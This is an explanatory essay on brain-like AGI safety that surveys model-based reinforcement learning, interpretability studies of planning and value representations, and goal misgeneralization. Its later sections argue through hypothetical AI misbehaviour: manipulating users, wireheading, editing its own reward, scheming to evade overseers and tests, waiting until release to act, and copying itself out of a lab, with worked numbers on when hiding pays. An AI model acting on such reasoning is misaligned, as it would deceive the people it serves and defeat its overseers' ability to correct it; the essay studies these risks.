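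MuZero can correct some of its errors because it keeps playing the real game. If it overrates a move, it will probably try it, get a worse result than predicted and be trained on that result. Dreamer 4 can't correct errors this way while it trains on recordings, so the penalty for straying from human behaviour is more important. V-JEPA 2-AC limits each movement to about 13 centimetres because larger movements were rare in its training data. The penalty and the movement limit both keep the search where the model is likely to be right, but they also exclude any good plan outside that area.

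### Would MuZero do anything without reward?

MuZero's equations mostly support Byrnes's remark, in *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (January 2026), that the program would act at random if its reward were always zero. With no reward, the targets for the predicted reward r are all 0, and those for the predicted value v shrink towards 0 because each is a discounted version of an earlier estimate. The search then has no basis for choosing one move over another.

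MuZero's behaviour would be arbitrary but not necessarily evenly random. Its policy learns to copy its search, and when all the values are equal, the search mainly follows the policy, so an accidental preference for moving left could persist or even grow. DreamerV3's entropy term would push it towards evenly random actions. DreamerV3 would also continue to learn what the world looks like, whereas almost nothing in MuZero's training would make it do so.

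In other systems, purposeful behaviour comes from something other than reward. V-JEPA 2-AC has no reward, and it picks up cups because a person gives it a goal. Agents that copy human play can make tools in Minecraft without reinforcement learning, although in the Dreamer 4 experiments the researchers selected successful play for them to copy. In both cases the purpose comes from people, so neither contradicts Byrnes's claim that goals need a source. But they show that the source need not be a reward function, which matters for language models because they learn most of what they do by imitation.

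### Do language models make these parts unnecessary?

A language-model agent writes its reasoning and actions as text. Developers may have trained it with reward, but it usually runs without a separate value module. If such agents can do everything people can, engineers don't need the architecture that Byrnes and LeCun describe.

In his January 2026 update, Byrnes wrote that language models fall "wildly, comically short" of founding a company and building it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. They can do parts of the work, but people have to assign the tasks and keep the project on course. He guessed that superintelligent brain-like AGI would arrive in 5 to 25 years, but said he wouldn't be surprised to be wrong in either direction.

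Measurements have changed quickly since then. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it estimated 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the most its current tasks can measure reliably. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and people supervise the work. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

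Agents did less well in an independent test by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which gave them two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results.

These figures show that language models can do more than short exercises. They are less direct evidence on Byrnes's test, because people still choose the research questions and check the answers. A founder spends years building a company without being given a list of well-defined tasks.

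His deeper reason is that he thinks the models' abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating human text, so they can't work things out far beyond what people already know. He argues that billions of people developed language and science from nothing, while billions of today's language models could not invent language unless their training data already contained it. New mathematics challenges this claim more directly than long tasks do. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. Byrnes could reply that the model already knew the methods and language of mathematics, but that knowledge would explain less the more original the results turn out to be.

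In a separate comment, Byrnes says that the ability he has in mind is learning a new domain on the fly, and that no particular task tests it well, because a model may already know how to do that task. This is a fair objection to many benchmarks, but it also makes his position hard to refute with the evidence that laboratories normally publish. A better test would remove a whole subject from a model's training data and see whether the model could master it through use, though removing every trace of a subject from so much text would be difficult.

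If language models pass such a test, they might have developed some of these parts during training. Researchers have found signs of planning inside game-playing networks that nobody designed to plan. Similarly, a trained network could contain something that works as a value module even if its code doesn't define one.

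## Probing trained networks: do the parts separate on their own?

Engineers designed DreamerV3 with a world model, an actor and a critic. Many other networks get only inputs, outputs and a training signal, and training determines what happens in between. If such networks developed a world model, a planner and a value module anyway, that would suggest that capable agents tend to need the divisions Byrnes describes. It would also give researchers an obvious place to look for a network's motives. The findings in this section come from artificial networks, several of them small ones that play games.

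### Reading a variable and changing it

When a network processes an input, each of its units takes a numerical value, its activation. A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to predict some variable from the activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, scores each possible answer k by multiplying the activations g by learned weights w_k and adding up the results:

score for k = w_k · g

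Suppose a probe's weights are (2, −1) for "the box will move left" and (−1, 1) for "the box will stay". Activations of (0.9, 0.3) give scores of 1.5 and −0.6, so the probe outputs "left".

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. The recordings from across the mouse brain had the same problem. A large probe might even compute the answer itself. Researchers therefore keep probes small and compare them with probes given only the network's raw input.

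To find out whether the network uses the variable, researchers change the activations (an intervention) and watch what the network does. Adding (−1, 1) to the activations above gives (−0.1, 1.3), and the scores become −1.5 for "left" and 1.4 for "stay". If the network now leaves the box alone, the variable probably helped determine its action.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes a case where the two methods give different results. The researchers gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and asked it either to name the language or to continue the text. They could read "Spanish" from its activations in both tasks. When they replaced the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French", the model said that the passage was in French, but it still continued the passage in fluent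 Spanish.

### A planner that nobody designed

In Sokoban, a puzzle game, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a model-free agent that plays it well. The agent runs several rounds of computation before each move, and it solves more puzzles when it is made to wait before its first move. This suggests planning, though elaborate rules of thumb might produce the same behavior.

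In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) hypothesized that an agent of this type would represent two directions for each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Linear probes predicted both much better from the agent's activations than from the raw board. The predicted directions usually formed routes from boxes to targets.

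The agent built these routes over several rounds of computation, extending them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often working on several at once. In some puzzles it started with a short route that was blocked and replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five moves, the routes they decoded predicted its later actions more accurately.

They then built puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its weights for a suitable direction to those at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent solved the puzzle by the long route after these edits and after edits that used random weights.

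| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe weights | Agent's path, random weights | Box's path, probe weights | Box's path, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure covers 200 puzzles, but these were 25 designs, each in eight orientations. The agent therefore uses these representations to choose its moves. The representations also appeared at about the same point in training as the agent's ability to benefit from extra time.

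The network's design made this easier, because its internal grid has the same layout as the board, so each square has a natural place in it. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

Planning also appeared here without a clear division between predicting, proposing and evaluating. The decoded variables forecast the agent's own behaviour, so they are both predictions and proposals. The agent must evaluate its routes somehow, since it replaces bad ones, but the study didn't identify a separate circuit that scores them.

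### Must a general agent contain a world model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem that applies to agents of any design, provided they are good enough at a wide enough range of goals. The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, which the agent observes fully. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of what follows each action never change. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent takes a goal and the history so far, and returns an action without any randomness. For every such goal, it must satisfy:

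P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

Here δ is the agent's maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent.

The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices between two incompatible subgoals. Suppose the agent has a 0.7 chance of finding a table each time it walks to the café. An experimenter who doesn't know this number gives the agent the goal of finding a table on either more than k of 100 visits or at most k of them. The agent's first action commits it to one of these options. If k is 50, a good agent commits to "more than 50". If k is 90, it commits to "at most 90". Its choice switches at about k = 70, so the experimenter can infer that the probability is about 0.7. The agent could not switch in the right place unless its policy contained this information.

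Repeating the procedure for every state and action recovers a model of the whole environment. If p is a true probability, the error in the recovered value is at most:

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With p at 0.7 and δ at 0.1, the limit is about 0.22 for goals with 11 steps and 0.07 for goals with 101. Agents that can pursue longer goals must therefore contain more accurate models. Rare events are an exception. If p is 0.01, the limit for 101 steps is about 0.015, which is larger than p, so the agent may not have learned about the event at all. Richens and colleagues also prove that agents that pursue only the immediate result of an action need no world model.

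They tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the average error in the recovered model still fell as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't observe everything.

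The theorem recovers the world model from the agent's behaviour, so it does not show that the parts of the network separate. The information could be spread across all the weights, and Richens and colleagues point out that the agent need not use it to plan. As with value equivalence, an agent that must serve many purposes has to know more about the world.

The theorem also does not identify the agent's own values, because it derives the world model from behaviour and a given goal. Planning derives behaviour from a world model and a goal, while inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what an agent wants, derives the goal from behaviour and a world model. Someone who faces an AGI with unknown motives can observe its behaviour but does not know its goal, so the theorem's procedure does not apply directly.

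### Moving a goal inside a maze network

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one it was trained for. One network learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

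Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, including Alexander Turner, one of the originators of shard theory, studied this network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). Using a few distances measured in each maze, they could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would go to the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The network was more likely to go when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after they accounted for the length of the path to it. This fits shard theory's claim that context activates particular influences.

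About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly maps the maze. The researchers found 11 channels that tracked the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze and checked whether the network's most likely move at a fork changed. It changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

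The researchers then changed a single activation out of 32,768. The network often headed for the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner, so the attraction to the corner seems to have persisted. This comes close to the evidence that would favour shards over a single value network. However, the researchers found only some of the circuits for one goal and none for the other. Moving the actual cheese redirected the network more reliably than editing all 11 channels did, so other circuits must also track the cheese.

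It is also unclear whether the edit changed a value or a belief. The channels represent where the cheese is, so the edit may have changed only the represented location and left the network's goal of reaching the cheese intact. To find a value module, researchers would need to make the network stop seeking the cheese while it still represents the cheese's location.

### When the actor and the critic disagree

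A critic seems an easier place to look for values, because engineers build it to estimate value. Langosco and colleagues tested one in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always beside a wall at the right end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end.

They compared the critic's estimates for 950 images with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall passable. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was touching the wall, so an agent with the same goal as its critic would have stopped there. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. Although the reward was for the coin, the critic had learned to value the wall and the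 actor had learned to go right.

Someone who inspected only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour. This can happen because the critic in this kind of agent helps train the actor but has no role when the actor chooses a move. A mismatch between critic and actor would have less effect in Byrnes's account, because valence can still stop a plan, although it can't supply a better one.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent miss it much less often. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines a training objective based on regret, the gap between the best possible reward and what the agent gets. Ordinary training maximises average reward, so rare levels with a misplaced coin have little effect on what the agent learns. Those levels matter more in minimax training, which tries to reduce the largest expected regret. In theory,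 this rules out goal misgeneralization as the paper defines it. In small grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, but they did not always find a policy that met the training objective.

### Signs of value in language models

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for value estimates in small open models. They used temporal-difference learning to train a probe to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The probe worked about as well when it could read fewer than 1% of a layer's activations. They call the units it relied on "value neurons".

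Before the model began to answer, these value neurons only moderately predicted whether its answer would be correct. Xu and colleagues scored each predictor by how often it ranked a question the model would get right above one the model would get wrong, so guessing scores 0.5. The value neurons averaged 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions. Question length alone averaged 0.62, and for the smallest model it predicted better than the neurons on both sets.

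The interventions had much larger effects. One model normally solved 75.2% of a set of mathematics problems. Setting the top 1% of value neurons to zero in a single layer reduced this to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer, while zeroing random units made almost no difference. The researchers also tested factual recall in one layer, where it barely changed. They describe this evidence as preliminary, partly because some of the chosen units may have unusually large activations, and removing those could disrupt later layers whatever the units represent.

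They also found "dopamine neurons", whose activity followed changes in the model's chance of success from one paragraph of its reasoning to the next. They measured this chance by letting the model finish its answer many times from each point and counting the correct answers. When they used the signal to choose among four continuations at each paragraph, accuracy averaged 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random.

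The experiments don't establish everything the names imply. A student can know that she will probably fail an exam without caring about it, and these units may likewise predict success without making the model pursue it. In the search experiment, the researchers chose the continuations. The units would count as a value module if their output affected which plan the model kept on its own. Researchers could test this by raising the units' activity during a mistaken line of reasoning and checking whether the model continues with that reasoning.

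### A shared workspace

Gurnee and colleagues looked for something broader than value. According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes in the brain share information through a hub that holds only a little at a time and makes its contents widely available. To look for a similar hub in language models, the researchers measured how a small change in a layer's activations affects the words the model is likely to produce, now or later. Averaging over 1,000 texts gives a matrix J for each layer. Apart from a rescaling step, the score for each word is then:

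word scores = W · J · g

Here g is the layer's activations and W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into words. High-scoring words are ones the model is ready to use, even if it never produces them. For example, when Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" scored highly in the middle layers. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps succeeded on 70% of 50 two-step questions.

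These word-like representations account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations, yet much of the model's reasoning depends on them. When the researchers removed the strongest ones across many layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify a text's sentiment.

The workspace has a limited capacity, somewhat like the Thought Generator. After the model had read a long list of unrelated words, the workspace held only about six of them at a time. But the model could follow an instruction to think about two concepts at once, and Byrnes expects the Thought Generator to hold one whole thought at a time.

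Facts and intentions share this workspace. In one experiment, researchers gave the model a record of past choices between A and B, ending with A, and told it that the last result had made it "happy" or "sad". Words such as "repeat" or "switch" then became active, and swapping one for the other reversed the model's next choice. Because the swap changed the chosen strategy and not the judgement behind it, the experiment doesn't locate a value module.

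The workspace also resembles Byrnes's scorecard in that many circuits read a small set of signals with fairly stable meanings. But those signals cover much of a vocabulary rather than a list of bodily reactions, and the circuits that read them are learned, not innate. Gurnee and colleagues also say they have no evidence that processing outside the workspace consists of separate modules.

Most of these experiments used Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a response by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. They explain that the report was still changing during their discussions with the team, partly because of their questions. Replications by other groups on other models would make the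 result more secure.

### Looking for a single value circuit

Networks with no explicit world model can learn to plan and can acquire knowledge of their environment, but none of these studies found a single circuit through which all of a network's preferences pass. Such a circuit might still exist in a network nobody has examined this way. In the maze network, however, even the pursuit of cheese depended on several overlapping circuits, so someone who removed only one of them might wrongly conclude that the motive was gone.

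A convincing search would need to change what the network chooses without changing its predictions, then check whether other circuits still produce the same preference. It would also need situations where the possible goals conflict. In CoinRun's training levels, going right, reaching the wall and getting the coin all required the same moves, so watching the agent there could not have shown which goal it was pursuing.

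A brain-like AGI would at least have value modules in known places, because its engineers would have put them there. But past valence would also shape the Thought Generator's proposals, and inspecting the value modules alone would miss the preferences reflected in those proposals.

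## Arguments that such a system would want the wrong things

Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, so the case that one would have bad motives relies on arguments about how training works, with some supporting evidence from simpler machines and from people. Byrnes, who made most of these arguments, set out an early version of the case in *My AGI Threat Model* (2021), which assumes a model-based reinforcement learning agent that keeps learning while in use.

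### Two gaps between the designers and the system

If designers want an assistant that makes its user better off, the reward function they write may fail to express that goal, and training may then produce a value function that doesn't match the reward.

A reward function can fail to express what the designers want. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an agent collected points by spinning in circles instead of following the course. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes looks for similar failures in a proposal by the reinforcement learning pioneers David Silver and Richard Sutton. Under this proposal, if a user asks to get fitter, the reward function might combine her heart rate, sleep and step count. Byrnes points out that an agent could raise the step count by attaching her tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing her to exercise.

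Silver and Sutton would also let the user's feedback adjust the reward function. Byrnes answers that a capable agent could pressure the user into giving good feedback. One possible reply is that a young system would be too weak to pressure anybody, and its clumsy attempts would earn bad feedback, so it would learn not to try. That may be right, but it only helps if the system still doesn't try once it is strong enough to succeed.

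Designers' beliefs can distort the reward too. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they think will bring it about. For example, a designer who believes exercise leads to good health might reward gym visits, which would give the agent a reason to send a user with an injured knee to the gym.

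The other gap is between the reward function and the value function, which the planner consults. A reader of *My AGI Threat Model* objected that the two functions shouldn't be equal. An agent rewarded for being high up gets a high reward at the top of a slide, but the value there is low because the agent is about to slide down. Byrnes accepted the correction. The gap is the error in the value function's estimate of future reward.

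Some error is very likely, because the value function has to evaluate ideas that the reward function has never scored. For example, a person can like or dislike the idea that the universe is infinite, or the idea of surgery on her own brainstem, but her opinion of either must come from generalising.

### A plan outside the training range

A small example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong even if the reward function is perfect. Let b be how much better off the user is, and s how strongly she says so. The value function is a weighted sum:

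value = w₁·b + w₂·s

Both weights start at 0. During training the assistant only ever gives honest help, so b and s are always equal. The first time it helps, both are 1 and the reward is 1, so the error is 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, each weight rises by 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5. The value is now 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which matches the reward, so further training of this kind changes nothing. "The user is better off" and "the user says so" each make up half of what the system values.

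Later the planner generates a plan to make the user dependent on its praise. She would be slightly worse off but would report more delight than anyone did in training, where s never went above 1.

| Plan | User is better off | User says so | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advice | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Manipulation | −0.2 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

The manipulative plan wins, but this result depends on how the value function generalises. Any two weights that add up to 1 would fit the training equally well, and manipulation wins only if the weight on s is above about 0.45. The manipulative plan would also lose, by 0.4 to 0.8, if the value function capped s at 1. But a planner that searches widely may find more extreme plans, and if one could push s to 10, a weight of 0.1 on s would be enough for it to win.

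What the system learns from carrying out the plan depends on the reward function. If the reward function measures how well off the user is, the reward is −0.2 and the prediction error is −0.2 − 0.9 = −1.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 0.52 and 0.28, the estimated value of manipulation falls to 0.46, and the system prefers honest advice, at 0.64. If the reward function measures what the user says, the reward is 2.0, and the estimated value of manipulation rises to 1.34, against 0.96 for honest advice. So a flawed reward function can strengthen the mistake it should have corrected. For some plans, such as the system copying itself out of the laboratory, even a correct reward would arrive too late.

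Trained agents do make errors of this general kind. The CoinRun critic, for example, learned to value the wall beside the coin. However, a cautious agent could avoid the error in the table, because honest advice scores 0.8 under every pair of weights that fits the training, while manipulation scores anywhere from −0.2 to 2.0. One of Byrnes's readers argues that any system good enough to do science will track such uncertainty and rate uncertain plans lower.

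### When the meaning of a concept changes

Byrnes expects an AGI to keep learning after its release. If it hears a new idea in conversation, it has to remember the idea and learn when the idea is useful, so both the world model and the value function must change. A reader doubted this because large language models can use a new idea within a conversation without changing their weights. Byrnes thinks this ability won't extend to whole new fields of knowledge.

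If he is right, a value can stay attached to a latent variable while the variable's meaning shifts. For example, a value module might multiply one latent variable, "the user wants this", by 1. A user on a diet has asked the system not to order cake. At first the variable tracks what she asks for, so ordering cake scores 0. Over the following months, the world model gets better at predicting what she will eat, and her cravings predict that better than her requests do. The variable gradually comes to track her cravings, so ordering cake now scores 0.8, even though the value module hasn't changed and the system received no reward for cake. Millidge's example of the woman who came to like low tariffs works in much the same way.

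In an example from Byrnes, an AGI is scrupulously helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book and concludes that everything has a mind. When it maps its old values onto its new picture of the world, it no longer values human lives above those of ants.

People's values survive many changes to their world models. A girl who learns that her mother is made of atoms doesn't stop loving her. But her innate circuits still respond to her mother's voice and face, which would help to correct her values if they drifted. A reward function could correct an AGI's values in the same way, but only in situations where it measures the right thing.

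### Approving a change to its own reward

People often interfere with their own rewards. Someone who wants to work puts her phone across the room to make checking it less tempting. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant. In Byrnes's terms, drinking is innately rewarding, but the alcoholic's value function assigns it a low value, which determines the choice.

We tend to side with the person in these cases. Byrnes suggests considering them from the position of whoever wrote the reward function, who would see an agent overruling the intended training signal. An AGI that understood its own construction could overrule that signal more thoroughly. It would approve a plan to change its reward function if the predicted results suited its present values.

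Such a change could also upset a balance between motives that the designers intended. Byrnes likes candy and likes being healthy. He says that if he could edit his own brain, he would seriously consider making candy less appealing, and he could wait to do it until he wasn't hungry. An AGI with several motives might similarly act on one of them to remove the others, and its designers might not be able to predict which would remain.

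A system might instead set its reward to the maximum and keep it there, which researchers call wireheading. A value function that assigns high value to high reward signals always fits the training data perfectly. According to *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, six assumptions are enough to conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent planning for the long term in an unknown environment would cause everyone to die. The essay builds on the paper *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. An argument that depends on six assumptions can be quite fragile. If they were independent and each had an 84% chance of being true, the chance that all six hold would be only about 35%.

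Supporters of shard theory hold that reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal. Turner writes in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that he misdirected thousands of hours into proving theorems about power-seeking because he assumed the opposite.

*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a mathematical toy model to explore when training should favour reasoning about reward over behaviour that gets reward without such reasoning. In the model, more diverse training makes this reward-seeking more likely, and enough diversity can make it dominate even if it was very rare at first. This makes sense because reasoning about reward can help in every environment, while a habit learned in one game may be useless in the next. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that some similar motives are at least as plausible as wanting reward and carry different risks.

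Turner's objection is a good argument against the claim that a trained system must want reward. It doesn't show that the system will value what it was rewarded for, because an agent that doesn't care about reward can still care about the wrong thing. It would then have a reason to stop future rewards from changing its values, much as people who refuse heroin protect what they care about now.

### A proposer that learns to please the judge

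In Byrnes's account, valence trains the Thought Generator, so it should get better at finding any blind spot in the value modules. This is worse than a random search happening to pick an overrated plan, because here the search improves with training.

For instance, suppose about one proposal in a thousand is manipulative and the rest are honest, with values of 0.9 for manipulation and 0.8 for honesty, as in the table. If each round of learning multiplies the frequency of a proposal by e raised to its value, the odds of manipulation grow by a factor of e^0.1, or about 1.105, per round. After 69 rounds, manipulative proposals are about as common as honest ones. An agent that practises in imagination, as Dreamer does, could go through all those rounds without carrying out a manipulative plan, so the real reward function would have no opportunity to penalize one.

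A reader of Byrnes's essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; "ASI" means artificial superintelligence) raised a closely related point. A planner optimises an internal estimate, so a long search can find plans that score very highly on "obedience" or "prudence" without being obedient or prudent. The reader also saw a reason for hope, because an agent that constantly fooled itself would be useless in the real world. Engineers will therefore have to solve the problem anyway, and the solution might make good motives more robust too.

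This seems partly right. Engineers will notice if a robot drops a cup that its world model wrongly represented as grasped. They are less likely to notice an error that produces good results on every measure they collect, such as when the system manipulates a user and she reports that she is delighted.

### Rewards that depend only on behaviour

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an outside observer could see of the agent's actions and the state of the world. Nearly all reward functions in use are behaviorist, including game scores and those learned from people's ratings of a chatbot's answers. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that they teach a capable agent to conceal things. By scheming, he means pretending to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control or do something very dangerous, even if no chance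 ever comes. He gives a longer version of the argument in *Self-dialogue* (2025), where he explains that he had long been unsure about this question.

His reasoning is that a penalty for lying looks exactly like a penalty for getting caught lying. Suppose that breaking a rule gains an agent 1 if nobody notices and costs it 5 if somebody does. Overseers catch 99% of obvious violations and 10% of subtle ones:

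obvious violation: 0.01 × 1 − 0.99 × 5 = −4.94

subtle violation: 0.90 × 1 − 0.10 × 5 = +0.40

An agent that can distinguish obvious violations from subtle ones will learn to avoid the obvious ones and value the subtle ones. Raising the penalty above 9 would make the subtle ones unattractive too. But if the agent then found violations that overseers catch only 1% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed 99.

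Byrnes expects the agent to generalise from hiding small things to hiding large ones. Almost any goal would be easier to achieve with a secret copy of the system outside the laboratory, gathering money and computers. He admits that this doesn't prove training would produce such a plan, because training often misses the best strategy, so he spends most of the essay on objections.

One objection is that overseers can set "honeypots", traps that look like safe opportunities to misbehave, and punish the agent when it takes them. Byrnes replies by comparing the agent to a prisoner who has been caught and punished for several escape attempts. If a riot leaves the gates open and no guards alive, the prisoner won't sit in his cell waiting for the police, because punishment taught him which attempts fail but he still wants to be free. This is a strong reply if the agent already wants what the overseers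 forbid. A system that met the traps before it formed any such desire might learn something different.

Another objection is that "follow the rules" is a simpler lesson than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". Byrnes answers that game-playing agents have no trouble learning exceptions. For example, they can learn that Pac-Man's ghosts are bad to touch except when they turn blue.

A third criticism led Byrnes to revise the essay. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had suggested that the reward function could get smarter along with the agent, for example through AI assistants that help people check the agent's work. Byrnes replied that the assistants would never be perfect. A critic answered that they only have to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them, and complained that Byrnes assumed the hostile system would have perfect abilities while the helpful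 ones would have flaws. Byrnes conceded that good assistants might stop an agent from progressing from small deceptions to large ones. He still thinks the agent would occasionally get away with something and learn to like doing so, as a child who enjoys climbing trees may come to want to go into space.

The critic also noted that training rewards behavior that succeeds within some limited time, so it shouldn't reinforce schemes that take years. Byrnes answered that planners aren't bound by the length of their training, and gave the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a thirty-year career plan. The example shows that an agent with a rich world model can make long plans, but not how often those plans would involve deception.

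Rewards that depend on an agent's thoughts have a similar problem. One reader suggested that the agent could learn to fake whatever internal sign of sincerity earned the reward. Byrnes partly agreed, and hasn't yet explained in detail which rewards of this kind his argument wouldn't apply to.

### When ordinary debugging stops working

Reinforcement learning researchers routinely deal with faulty rewards. They train an agent, and if they don't like what it does, they switch it off, change the reward or the environment, and train it again. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop". He thinks it works well today and will keep working for a while, but will eventually fail suddenly, because a good enough planner will anticipate correction and plan around it as it would any other obstacle.

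An agent might want something its programmers don't. If it acts on this now, it gains 1, after which they notice and retrain it. If it behaves well until its release, it has a 20% chance of an opportunity worth 10, for an expected gain of 2. An agent that looks only one step ahead takes the 1 and exposes the fault, while a better planner waits. The programmers then see bad behaviour disappear as their systems get better at planning, which is also what they would see if they had fixed the problem.

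With a 5% chance of success, waiting would be worth only 0.5, and the better planner would expose itself too. The loop therefore fails only if the agent has an unwanted long-term motive, knows that its programmers would correct it, and has a reasonable chance of getting away with it. For a while, agents might try to conceal things and do it badly. Byrnes worries that programmers would respond to these warnings by training away the visible symptoms.

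He is also pessimistic about testing. No test environment covers everything a system may go on to learn, and a smart system may be able to tell when it is being tested. Inspecting its thoughts would help, but he expects that if researchers found scheming and repeated the same training, they would get the same result. Training the system until the signs of scheming disappeared might only teach it to hide the scheming. Future inspection tools could turn out better or worse than he expects.

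### Why language models are a disputed counterexample

Language models mostly follow instructions sensibly, although companies train them with rewards that depend on behaviour. Byrnes attributes this to imitation. Most people aren't ruthless, so a system that imitates them won't be ruthless by default either. In the first stage of training, a model shown that the next letter is "a" becomes more likely to output "a", whether or not it has any desires. People copy each other less automatically. A teenager may take up skateboarding because someone she admires does it, and avoid it if someone she despises does.

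Reinforcement learning plays a growing part in training language models. Byrnes reported in 2025 that models trained with more of it had often lied and cheated, and he expects more of this behavior as the influence of human text weakens. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann similarly argue in a peer-reviewed position paper that models trained on text and then fine-tuned could learn to deceive for higher reward and pursue unintended goals by seeking power. So concern about these failures isn't limited to people who expect a brain-like design.

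Byrnes attributes good behaviour to imitation and bad behaviour to reinforcement, which could make his view hard to refute, but he has described two results that would confuse him. He would "definitely" feel confused if a company trained a capable system from a random start using only reinforcement learning and it wasn't ruthless. He would "probably" feel confused if a model had so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning was no longer in any recognisable language, and it still wasn't ruthless.

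The disagreement is partly about systems that learn for a very long time. Byrnes doubts that language models could invent new sciences on their own over thousands of years. Even if they could, they would need a standard for deciding which ideas to keep. He thinks that standard would amount to an objective, and that learning from it would eventually erase the decency they had learned from human text. If a system started with human text and added an equal amount of new training material each year, human text would make up half the total after one year and a tenth after nine.

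A more optimistic reader answered that developers could keep adding training in good character, so that its share of the training never shrinks to nothing. The system might also interpret new experiences through its existing values, as people do, and check whether its updates fit them. The reader thought this would more than 50% likely produce "nice AIs", but was less confident about superintelligence. The proposal answers the objection about dilution, but it does not resolve a question left open by Byrnes's argument about behaviour-only rewards, which is whether character training would shape what the system wants or only how it behaves while somebody is checking.

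### Would such a system be ruthless?

Byrnes makes his broadest claim in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, where he says he expects a brain-like superintelligence to lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves its goals, and not to care whether people live or die, unless someone invents new techniques to prevent this. He argues that a system acting at random would be astronomically unlikely to found companies or invent new sciences, so something must explain how it finds the right actions. He thinks only two explanations work in practice, imitation and consequentialism. He uses "consequentialism" to mean having desires about the future and searching for actions that fulfil them. Such a search uses whatever works, so a desire like "it's good if the human is happy" can lead the system to drug the human.

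Many readers pointed out that people pursue goals and mostly aren't ruthless. Byrnes agrees and attributes this to innate social drives. In his view, the human reward function makes kindness and fitting in feel good in themselves, and nobody knows how to write one like it for a machine. He thinks a solution probably exists, though a decent human character might also require a human body and a childhood among people.

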